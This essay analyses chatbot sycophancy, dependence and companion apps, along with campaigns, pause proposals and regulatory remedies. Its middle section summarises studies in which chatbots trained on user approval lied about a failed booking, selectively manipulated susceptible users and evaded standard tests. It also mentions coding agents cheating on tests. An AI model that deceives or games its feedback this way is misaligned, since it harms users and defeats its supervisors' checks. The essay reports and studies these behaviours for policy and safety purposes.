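A training pause might also help people who aren't yet dependent, by delaying models that could be much better at persuasion than today's. In its March 2025 advice on the Trump administration's AI plan, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked for a ban on models capable of "superhuman persuasion and manipulation". If such models are possible, they could be far more persuasive than today's companion apps, and it would be much easier to stop them before release than after millions of people had come to rely on them.

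A complete ban on companion apps would affect the woman in the example most, in both good and bad ways. If she lost her only company overnight, she might be in more danger that week than the week before. A regulator could reduce the risk by requiring companies to give notice, cut users' hours gradually and offer help from a person. Even then, she could move to ChatGPT or another general chatbot, so a ban that covers only companion apps might do little more than change which product she depends on.

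For a teenager who already depends on a chatbot, a ban on children's use has the same drawback as a ban on the product. But the case for it is stronger, because children's consent is weaker and a teenager usually has more adults around who could help. Character.AI voluntarily imposed a pause of this kind in November 2025, when it banned open-ended conversations for under-18s.

### How safety campaigners took up chatbots

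The Future of Life Institute, the organisation behind the 2023 letter, now also campaigns on harm to users. In February 2026 it launched Protect What's Human, an advertising campaign for AI regulation that could spend up to $8 million, starting in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina. *Future of Life Institute Launches Multimillion Dollar Nationwide AI Regulation Campaign* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's chief executive, Anthony Aguirre, saying that AI is "influencing young minds in deeply troubling ways", and Megan Garcia, Setzer's mother, objecting to "machines designed to get more clicks for money".

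The adverts are gentle. In one, according to Combs in *Protect what's human*, a narrator asks whether the next generation will grow up with the friends, teachers and "first dates that shaped us". Another praises the hands that built America, and neither passage mentions extinction.

The institute's other big project that spring was more specific. The Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) has 33 principles, which a coalition agreed in New Orleans in January and published in March. One would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that people can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Several others deal directly with attention harms:

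- Companies must not use emotional attachment to exploit children.
- Chatbots must go through testing before release, as drugs do, for effects such as more suicidal thoughts and worse mental disorders.
- AI should not cause addiction or compulsive use through manipulation, "sycophantic validation, or attachment formation".
- AI should not exploit data about users' mental or emotional states.

The principle on addiction covers adults as well as children, so it goes further than most state chatbot laws. The Declaration also calls for time limits on lawsuits to account for harms that emerge slowly, such as dependence.

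Testing chatbots like drugs would amount to a pause on new products, because companies would have to wait for the results. Suppose 4% of people have suicidal thoughts in a given year, and a new chatbot raises this to 5%. By the standard formula for comparing two groups, a year-long trial would need about 6,700 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Tests with simulated users would be much faster, but much less like a drug trial. The Declaration doesn't specify which kind of test to require or what to do about chatbots already on sale.

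Its unusual mixture of supporters includes the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, PauseAI, the Center for Humane Technology, Yoshua Bengio, Megan Garcia and Steve Bannon, President Trump's former strategist. Signatories agree only with the "spirit" of the principles, so a union that signed because of jobs hasn't necessarily endorsed a ban on superintelligence. Other groups have stressed the parts that suit them. In *Stop the Race to Replace Humans* (2026), a petition supporting the Declaration, Ekō complains that AI is being used to "addict our children" and fill the media with slop.

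### What the institute's poll found

The institute tested the principles in a poll of 1,004 likely US voters on 19 and 20 February 2026. These are some of the results in the Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026):

| Principle | Agree |
|---|---|
| Humans should be able to understand, limit and override AI systems | 85% |
| Companies must not exploit children through emotional attachment | 77% |
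| Chatbots should undergo safety testing before release | 74% |
| AI should not cause addiction or compulsive use | 74% |
| Superintelligence should be prohibited until it is safe and has public support | 69% |

The institute commissioned the poll to support principles it had helped to write, and most of them are hard to disagree with, such as the principle that companies should not exploit children. When a more informative question gave voters two options, 73% wanted AI to stay out of meaningful relationships and children to get extra protection, while 15% thought AI should be free to act as a tutor, coach or companion if users want one. Because the question didn't separate children from adults, the result doesn't show how many voters would restrict an adult's chatbot.

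The poll also left out the drawbacks. Voters might answer differently if testing meant waiting a year for a better chatbot, or if protecting children meant showing identification. The poll's margin of error is 4.7 percentage points, compared with about 3.1 for a simple random sample of the same size, so it is only as precise as a simple random sample of about 435 people.

That is still precise enough to suggest that the eight-point gap between protecting children and prohibiting superintelligence is real. But only 9% opposed the prohibition, so the rest of the gap comes from people who had no firm view. Voters seem to accept both ideas but find protecting children easier to judge.

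### New priorities or a new message?

A sceptic could say that the institute still cares mainly about superintelligence and talks about children because the topic is persuasive. Message tests that safety campaigners ran or hoped to use had already found that extinction was the least motivating subject. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* describes a wider change of strategy. For about a decade, wealthy donors had paid for efforts to convince elite institutions of the danger. Safety groups now sponsor YouTube videos and train people who make them.

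A small detail of the campaign fits this reading. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), the press release announcing the Declaration, called the principle on exploiting children the second most popular in the poll. In the published results, at least four principles scored higher, including one requiring AI to identify itself as artificial. This may be a simple mistake, but it promotes the issue that works best in advertising.

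Ben Cumming, the institute's head of communications, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that "this is the only issue where you've got Steve Bannon and Ralph Nader" on the same side, along with Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders. The newspaper points out that these new allies don't necessarily share the movement's most extreme fears. An alliance like this needs principles that each member can support for their own reasons.

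Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, is more critical. She thinks the money flowing to the opposing camps in AI has polarised the field and weakened policy just when the effects on civil rights need more attention. Her complaint is about the safety movement and its opponents in general. Her own organisation endorsed the Declaration, so she evidently finds its principles worth supporting.

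There is also evidence that the institute's interest in present harms is real. In October 2023, it published a letter with Encode Justice, a youth campaign group, on addressing both current harms and future threats. Since March 2026, it has worked with Florida's state agencies on training for crisis counsellors and a form for families to report harm from companion apps. The form does nothing to stop superintelligence, and an organisation seeking only publicity would have little reason to produce it.

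The institute seems to have added a priority while keeping its old one. It still describes its mission as steering technology "away from extreme large-scale risks", and it still wants superintelligence prohibited. Other safety groups have changed less. ControlAI, which also endorsed the Declaration, worked with creators on videos with titles such as "This 17-Second Trick Could Stop AI From Killing You".

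Hard bargaining would reveal more about campaigners' motives than their adverts do. Suppose a state legislature offered to require chatbot testing if campaigners dropped their demands on frontier models. A group that cared equally about both might accept, while a group that was raising chatbot harms to attract support would probably refuse. The motive matters to users mainly because it affects whether the campaigners will still be involved in five years, when the adverts have stopped and state officials have to enforce the rules.

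### Pauses for children

Child-safety groups have proposed narrower pauses. Fairplay, an American group that opposes marketing to children, runs a campaign called *Childhood Made by Humans* that asks for a five-year pause on generative AI in schools, from preschool through high school. School leaders would spend that time testing whether the products are safe, help children learn, and respect the role of teachers. Schools would not use products that failed.

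Unlike the 2023 letter, this proposal applies the burden of proof to products that people already use, but it wouldn't do much for a teenager who is attached to a chatbot. American pupils spend about 1,200 hours a year at school, less than a quarter of their waking hours, and they probably use companions most at other times. Fairplay justifies the pause partly by citing teenagers who killed themselves after chatbots encouraged them to, but the best-known of them, Sewell Setzer, was using a companion app, not school software. A pause might help more with prevention, since a child whose teacher hands out a chatbot may conclude that chatbots are safe.

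Fairplay has also proposed a People-First Chatbot Bill, a model for legislators. It would treat chatbots as products rather than outlaw them, so a company would be responsible for a harmful chatbot as it would be for a faulty airbag. The group admits that this wouldn't solve every problem. It has also warned parents about chatbot toys, which companies market for children as young as infants, and it wants YouTube to remove AI-generated videos from its service for children. Jonathan Haidt and others signed a letter accusing those videos of "hijacking" children's attention.

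Some legislators want to ban certain AI products for minors. The GUARD Act, which US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would prohibit companies from offering AI companions to minors and require them to check users' ages. In January 2026, California state senator Steve Padilla proposed a four-year ban on selling toys with built-in chatbots to children.

A ban on companion chatbots would protect children who haven't started using one, if the age checks work. Checking ages means collecting identification or other personal information from adults too. Legislators also have to define what counts as a companion chatbot. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter chatbot bill in October 2025 because he thought it was broad enough to stop minors from using such tools altogether.

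The toy ban is easier to enforce, since inspectors can find toys on a shelf and the buyers are adults. It would also come before most families own one of these toys. A child who already has a talking bear would keep it, but if the manufacturer switched off the service that makes it talk, a parent would have to explain why the bear had stopped answering.

There is little evidence that AI toys cause harm, and Fairplay speaks of "substantial concern" rather than proof. But it sees no evidence of benefits either, and children would lose little from a four-year delay because they have other toys. They could lose more from a five-year pause in schools if some AI products turn out to be good at teaching.

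### The slowdown proposals of autumn 2026

By the autumn, people inside the companies were asking for a slowdown too. In the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed slower development within nine hours of each other on 12 September.

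Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a three-step plan and said "we owe it to humanity to try" (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*). The plan aims to give safety measures time to catch up, according to ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026). OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved "alignment and monitoring" well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. His concern is whether people can control and supervise AI systems, and a company could solve that problem completely and still sell a chatbot that keeps lonely people talking all night.

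Team Human's *Keep Humans in Control of AI* is a petition led by YouTube creators, which the Center for AI Safety will deliver to lawmakers. Its questions cover scams, deepfakes, human extinction and how many children will grow up shaped by "algorithms no parent chose", but its only demand is to slow down AI. It proposes tracking specialised chips and having the US, China and other major nations agree on a speed limit, enforced by an international watchdog. These measures would not affect the algorithms that children already use.

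The proposals treat users quite differently:

| Proposal | What it would slow or stop | What it contains about harm to users |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Human AI Declaration (March) | Superintelligence, and the release of untested chatbots | Addiction, emotional attachment and suicidal thoughts |
| *Pacing the Frontier* (July) | Automated AI development | Nothing specific in the statement |
| Team Human (autumn) | Smarter-than-human AI | A question about children and algorithms, but no demand |
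| White House accord (September) | Nothing | A promise to build customers' trust |

President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, but it isn't a slowdown. Basu sums up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Mascellino (2026) points out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it creates no new legal requirements, though Trump called it morally binding. Amodei told reporters it was only "a start".

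The accord described in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) has four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports. The passages that the article quotes and paraphrases name cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. They mention trust with "customers and the public", but not dependence, children or mental health.

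These layers wouldn't necessarily catch a chatbot that harms its users, because the auditors check whether a company's controls work as intended. An auditor could have confirmed that all of OpenAI's launch tests were working in April 2025 and still missed the sycophancy in that month's update, because none of the tests covered it. OpenAI has since added a test for emotional reliance, and the accord's list of dangers appears to be open-ended, so the company could ask its auditors to check that test too.

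Companies also have a reason to deal with engagement together. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that if one lab slowed down alone, its rivals would overtake it. Similarly, a company that ends conversations at midnight may lose users to one that doesn't. The accord's signatories have agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and three of them, OpenAI, Google and Meta, run some of the world's most popular chatbots. At one of those meetings, they could agree, without pausing AI development, that their chatbots won't try to keep users who say goodbye.

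## The case for more policy attention to attention harms, and the objections

AI companies could stop their chatbots from pressuring users to keep chatting, even without a law requiring it. People who want governments to act anyway rely mainly on four arguments. One compares chatbots with social media. The others are that attention harms share a technical cause with loss of control, that they can add up to a catastrophe, and that regulating them gives governments practice for regulating more dangerous AI. If any of the last three is right, even someone who cares only about catastrophic risk has a reason to support work on attention harms.

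### The social media precedent

Belli (2026) argues in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got* that governments let social media companies judge the safety of their own products until the harm was widespread, and are doing the same with chatbots. In 2017, Belli co-founded what became Twitter's machine-learning ethics team.

This argument assumes that social media did serious harm, that earlier rules would have prevented some of it, and that chatbots are similar enough to need the same treatment. Researchers still dispute how much harm social media did. Belli's best evidence is about how companies behave when outsiders depend on their goodwill, not about any of these assumptions. In 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying its political adverts. Twitter ended free access to its data for academics in 2023 and began charging up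 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. In 2024 Meta closed CrowdTangle, a tool for monitoring posts on Facebook and Instagram.

That data would not have settled whether feeds make teenagers depressed, but the pattern is a good reason not to rely on platforms to share data voluntarily. The EU's Digital Services Act has since given researchers a legal right to study platforms' public and private data.

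Chatbots are harder for outside researchers to study than social media feeds, because anyone can collect public posts but only the user and the company see a chatbot conversation. Researchers have to ask users to donate their records. Chatbot companies also learn more about people. A social media company has to guess from someone's clicks that they are lonely, while chatbot users often say so. OpenAI already shows adverts to some ChatGPT users, which gives it a commercial use for what they reveal.

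The main objection is that the comparison with cigarettes assumes harms that researchers haven't established and borrows remedies that didn't work. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a US think tank, makes both points in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (2026). It argues that research ties cigarettes to cancer beyond dispute, while no comparable research ties social media or chatbots to health harms of that size. It expects people to dismiss warning labels on chatbots without reading them, as they do with cookie banners.

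Brookings notes that scientists are still debating the evidence, but that nearly all the professional and government bodies that have reviewed it, including the World Health Organization and the American Psychological Association, express concern about children's health. Their agreement makes precaution more reasonable, though it adds no new data.

ITIF is more convincing about the remedies. *Scientists Created an Entire Social Network Where Every User Is a Bot* (Tangermann, 2025) describes a simulation in which researchers tried six popular fixes for echo chambers. The fixes had modest effects at best, and showing posts in chronological order pushed extreme content to the top. The users were all chatbots, and the study was about polarisation, so it can't show what would reduce compulsive use. In the 2020 experiments with real people, feeds that were mostly chronological cut the time spent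 on Facebook and Instagram. Chronological feeds might therefore reduce compulsive use but make extreme content more prominent.

The claim that chatbots are following the same course is also partly out of date. California passed its chatbot law less than three years after ChatGPT's launch, which is fast for technology regulation. But the US has repeated its mistake on data access, and the precedent supports a data access law much more strongly than it supports time limits or warning labels.

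### Training on a stand-in for what people want

Companies can't write down everything people want, so they train models on something they can measure, such as users' ratings. A model that becomes very good at earning ratings may do so in ways nobody intended, such as flattery. People who fear losing control of AI expect the same problem in far more capable systems, which might deceive their supervisors because deception earns high scores. If they are right, a flattering chatbot is an early, mild case of that problem, and learning to fix it could help with the more dangerous cases.

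Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when developers train a chatbot directly on users' approval. They started with a small Meta model that already had safety training. Other language models simulated the users and gave each reply a thumbs up or thumbs down. After each round, the researchers trained the chatbot towards the upvoted replies and away from the downvoted ones, then collected new conversations with the updated version.

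Within a few rounds, the chatbot was encouraging simulated therapy clients who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a ticket booking failed, it told the user that the booking had succeeded, because users who heard about the error tended to give poor ratings.

In a second version of the therapy test, only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The chatbot learned to pick them out from their background information and gave everyone else sound advice. A simple example shows why such a small group can be enough:

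average rating = 0.98 × (rating from most users) + 0.02 × (rating from susceptible users)

Suppose that approval counts as +1 and disapproval as −1, and that 98% of users approve only of sound advice while the other 2%, who are susceptible, approve only of encouragement. On average, a chatbot that gives everyone sound advice scores 0.96, and one that encourages everyone scores −0.96. A chatbot that tells the two groups apart and gives each what it likes scores 1. Training favours the highest-scoring behaviour, even when the advantage is only 0.04.

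Williams and colleagues tried two safeguards, and neither worked reliably. Mixing standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75% of the total, barely reduced the harmful behaviour. Using another model to filter out bad conversations before training often helped, but in the booking test, the chatbot trained this way talked users out of their trips instead of lying about them. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect any change.

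The experiment shows that approval can teach a chatbot to manipulate people, not that it has done so in a commercial product. Williams and colleagues concede that their simulated users aren't representative of real ones in every setting. The largest model they tried was also small by commercial standards, and the conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, long enough for manipulation but far too short for dependence to develop.

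Later studies of real chatbots and users support part of the result. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50% more than people did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. The flattery made users trust the models more, which gives companies little reason to reduce it.

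*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in more than 500,000 conversations that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had rated. Users gave a higher share of thumbs up than average to conversations that could distort their beliefs, moral judgements or actions. Ratings were low where users had acted on the chatbot's advice and showed signs of regretting it, but stayed high where users had adopted a false belief. Ratings can therefore discourage only the harm that users notice.

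Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, the software that scores replies during training. They wrote 360 prompts meant to tempt Claude into taking over a user's judgement, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to choose among them. Its choices didn't change the rate of harmful replies much. So Anthropic's training signal seems to be safer than users' raw approval, though it doesn't protect users much.

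The most serious challenge to the shared-cause argument came in November 2026. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three small open models, using three tests for a total of nine comparisons. After learning to imitate examples of good replies, but before preference training, the models already had at least 92% of the sycophancy they had after preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

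If sycophancy comes mainly from the examples a model imitates, it is a weaker illustration of what happens when a model pursues a score. But commercial models wrote many of those examples after going through preference training themselves, and Yang and colleagues say they couldn't trace that influence. They also found that preferred replies were, on average, closer to the models' internal pattern for sycophancy than rejected ones. None of this contradicts the simulation, since the three open models weren't trained on live users' approval. OpenAI did add such a signal to ChatGPT in April 2025 and withdrew the update because of its results.

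There is good evidence that training on approval can produce manipulation, but the evidence is mixed on how much of today's sycophancy comes from that training. The link to loss of control is still mostly an inference. The closest evidence for it is the false booking confirmations, in which the chatbot hid a failure from the person judging it. A supervisor would worry about the same behaviour in a much more powerful agent. But the chatbot didn't try to avoid being shut down or to gain access to anything.

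Two problems with the same cause may also need different fixes. A company could make its chatbot much less manipulative by no longer using thumbs-up data, while its coding agents kept cheating on the tests they are trained to pass. This argument therefore supports rules that require companies to disclose what they reward in training, as well as research on training methods. It doesn't support break reminders, because they leave the training unchanged.

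### Whether small harms can add up to a catastrophe

Most accounts of existential risk describe a single disaster. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls these risks decisive and contrasts them with accumulative ones, in which many smaller social harms gradually weaken a society until it passes a critical threshold. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, similarly argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and government bit by bit as AI takes over their roles, without any sudden leap in what AI can do.

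Attention harms play only a small part in either account. Kasirzadeh's list of converging dangers includes manipulation by AI assistants, along with surveillance, economic disruption, security threats and violations of rights. Kulveit and colleagues focus largely on people losing their jobs and their usefulness to institutions. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) maps gradual loss of control in the same way. In its diagram, AI displaces workers, who then can't afford basic necessities, and heavy chatbot use isn't part of that chain.

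Sharma and colleagues supply a link between the two subjects. Two of the four, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*. They expect people to compete first with teams of humans and AI assistants, before they compete with AI working alone. If the humans in those teams let the assistant decide what is true and what matters, and such teams do better than people working alone, more and more important work will reflect values that nobody chose. From attention harm to catastrophe, the full chain would run as follows:

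1. People come to depend on chatbots that flatter them.
2. Their judgement gets worse, or they hand their decisions over.
3. Enough people do this to change how companies, voters and governments behave.
4. Institutions stop correcting AI systems that act against people's interests.
5. People can't regain control even when they want to.

Some evidence supports the first two steps. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. In about one in 2,000, they found signs that a user had adopted a false belief with the chatbot's help. They think the true rate is higher, because people often don't return to report what happened. But they couldn't track users across conversations, so they can't tell whether a user's judgement declined over time.

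Nobody has tested the last three steps of Kasirzadeh's argument. Most societies are well governed even though many of their people hold false beliefs. The argument also depends on a threshold for collapse, and without an estimate of that threshold, a government can't know whether halving chatbot dependence would prevent a collapse or make no difference.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that both accounts include only feedback that makes things worse. In them, society slides towards disaster with hardly any opposition, whereas real people organise, argue and push back. With chatbots, for example, within two years of the news of Sewell Setzer's death, parents had sued, states had passed laws, and Character.AI had banned children from open-ended chats.

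Attachment might also weaken that kind of resistance. Some users who depended on GPT-4o, an older ChatGPT model, turned against OpenAI, which suggests that attached users can lobby for the product. In the Claude data, most users who adopted false beliefs and acted on them kept believing them, so they are unlikely to demand regulation.

The accumulative argument is a reason to measure how chatbots affect judgement in large populations. It doesn't yet justify treating an hour of compulsive use as a contribution to existential risk, and economists are likely to object that lost jobs are a more direct route to the same result.

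### Regulating chatbots as practice

Few other AI issues move politicians as much as child safety does. Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* suggests that this pressure might draw attention to other dangers too. A stronger version of the idea is that learning to audit chatbots and investigate incidents would better prepare government agencies to do the same for models that could help build weapons.

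Regulating attention harms can prepare regulators for catastrophic risks only if the tasks are similar and the same people do both. Some of the tasks are similar, since any regulator has to define an incident, set a deadline for reporting it, protect employees who speak up, and keep companies' secrets. Chatbots also produce plenty of incidents to learn from, while a regulator of catastrophic risk may wait years for one.

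Auditors could also learn which data to examine. The manipulative chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiment passed standard tests, and checking conversations like those used in training was a more promising way to catch them. Outsiders usually can't do that because only the developer has the conversations. An agency that had already gained the right to see a companion app's training data would know what to ask for when it examined a frontier model.

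The statistical methods transfer less well to catastrophic risks. If an auditor checks 3,000 random conversations and finds none in which the chatbot pressures the user to stay, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. But nobody can release a dangerous model 3,000 times to see how often it causes a disaster. Judging whether a model could help someone grow a virus also takes biologists and sometimes secret information, and a consumer agency has neither.

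Under current laws, the practice would often go to officials who don't handle frontier models. According to ITIF, California's chatbot law requires companies to report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention on how many times they referred users to crisis services and on their procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. A different office receives reports about frontier models. Counting referrals also doesn't teach anyone to investigate an incident, since a high count could mean that the chatbot is harmful, careful, or widely used.

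There is no direct evidence that these skills transfer, and governments now have less need to practise on chatbots. New York and Illinois will soon receive incident reports under their laws on catastrophic risk, and they can learn from those instead. The argument is strongest where one body, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, would test both kinds of product.

### Objections to regulating chatbots at all

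ITIF sees the alarm over chatbots as another moral panic, like earlier ones over television and video games, and considers "addiction" a misleading word for heavy use. Past false alarms are a fair reason for caution. But ITIF shares many of the concerns. It criticises features that exploit "children's inability to understand that they are being manipulated", such as rewards that users lose if they don't log in every day, and a companion that acts sad when its user stays away. It also says that recent suicides show a clear need for effective rules. The dispute is therefore more about how to regulate than whether to, and ITIF would rather give parents control of these features than ban them.

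ITIF has a good point about vague terms. A New York bill would ban outputs that "prioritize flattery or sycophancy", and a California one would ban excessively sycophantic responses. Some users might think a chatbot sycophantic for saying please. ITIF also argues that users enjoy affirming language, which is true but doesn't show that it is good for them. Legislators could avoid the vagueness by naming a testable behavior, such as agreeing with a user who says that the police have put a chip in their head.

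Another objection is that rules differ from state to state. According to StateScoop, ITIF is concerned that inconsistent definitions make compliance harder and divert effort from safeguards that work. The cost falls mainly on small companies, since large ones can afford the lawyers. Many states have copied California, which limits the problem. A single federal law would remove it, but might replace stricter state rules.

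ITIF wants such laws to distinguish companion apps from general chatbots, which it thinks often pose a negligible risk of dependence. That is surely true of a shop's customer service bot, but doubtful for ChatGPT or Claude. The vast majority of Claude users who had become attached were attached to Claude itself, not to a character they had invented. A law limited to companion apps would not cover these users.

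Adults' freedom is a stronger objection. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, points out that courts have blocked earlier online safety laws partly because parental controls were a less restrictive alternative. No such alternative exists for adults, who would have to set limits for themselves. Common Sense Media replies that technology is "more powerful and persuasive than the notion of personal responsibility". As a general principle, that would justify restricting almost anything people enjoy. It works better against specific tactics, such as a chatbot obstructing an adult's attempt to leave, because these interfere with the adult's choice of whether to spend the evening with it.

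Some protections also threaten privacy. The CHATBOT Act, a bill that senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz introduced in April 2026, would create family accounts that let parents supervise their children. EFF, a digital rights group, warns that the resulting archives of conversations would attract hackers and lawyers. For a gay teenager with hostile parents, the archive could be more dangerous than the chatbot. EFF also objects to subjecting teenagers to rules modelled on a law for children aged 12 and under.

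Limits on chatbot use could deprive lonely people of something they value. ITIF cites a study in which one in eight adolescents used chatbots for mental health advice, and says that shortages of mental health professionals affect more than 122 million Americans. These figures reflect how much people want help, but they don't measure whether chatbots provide it. Sharma and colleagues cite two randomised trials of sustained use, neither of which found a clear long-term benefit to well-being. Some people may still benefit a great deal, and a nightly limit could take away their only company, while rules against manipulation would not.

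The last objection is that work on attention harms takes time away from larger dangers. Legislatures have so far passed laws on both, but the two may still compete for political momentum. Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*, warns that politicians might use the momentum behind child safety to pass a narrow fix such as an age gate, as they did with social media. They may then feel that they have dealt with AI. People who put catastrophic risks first therefore have a reason to care which chatbot rules pass, and to prefer ones that would also be useful for frontier models.

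### Comparing the remedies

The main proposals differ in how soon they could work and in what they ask of companies.

| Remedy | What a company must do | Main strength | Main weakness | Use against catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of care | Take reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm | Covers tactics nobody has thought of yet | Courts may take years to settle what is reasonable | Some, if it covers frontier models |
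| Limits on design features | Remove or switch off named features | Easy to check | Companies can move to other features | Almost none |
| Independent testing | Let outsiders test a product before launch and major updates | Can find problems before users do | No agreed test for dependence | Considerable |
| Data access for researchers | Let outsiders study how people use the product | Measures harm to real users | Conversations are private | Some |

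Nonnecke (2026) argues for a duty of care by comparing chatbots with toys, which have to meet safety standards before children play with them. Chatbot companies, however, have no test for dependence equivalent to a toy maker's check for parts small enough to choke on. ITIF predicts that companies facing such a vague duty would protect themselves by blocking conversations about suicide, eating disorders and sexuality, including helpful ones. A duty of care would work better once testing had produced standards for the courts to use.

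Limits on design features could start soonest. The Senate Commerce Committee (2026) says in its summary of the CHATBOT Act that some companies use rewards, nudges and notifications to keep children "hooked on conversations". Colorado has prohibited rewards at unpredictable intervals. Lists of specific features go out of date, however. The chatbot that could no longer get away with lying began discouraging trips to earn the same reward, and a company could similarly replace a prohibited feature with another that protects the same income. *What if AI systems weren’t chatbots?* (2026) proposes a more radical redesign, with less conversation and more tools that don't imitate a person. That might suit office software, but it wouldn't appeal to people who want someone to talk to.

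Testing has to cover updates as well as launches, since the sycophantic ChatGPT of April 2025 was an update to an existing product. The SAFE KIDS Act would require companies to assess risks to children before launch, before major updates and every year, according to *Protecting Children from Harmful AI Chatbots* (2026), a summary from Senator Curtis's office. But a company that assesses itself chooses the method and decides what counts as harm, which is Belli's complaint. Belli prefers the EU's approach to food, where the law defines what is safe and national authorities take their own samples. A chatbot regulator could begin with the behaviours that are easiest to test, such as pressuring users to stay and agreeing with delusions, and add dependence when researchers know how to measure it.

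Data access would fill the largest gap in the evidence without taking any features away from users. It raises privacy concerns, but Sharma and colleagues partly addressed this by having Claude classify the 1.5 million conversations and summarise them in groups, so they could study patterns without publishing anyone's words. A law could require companies to run outside researchers' questions through a similar system. However, the method treats each conversation separately, and dependence develops over months. To study dependence, companies would also have to link each person's conversations over time, preferably only with that person's consent.
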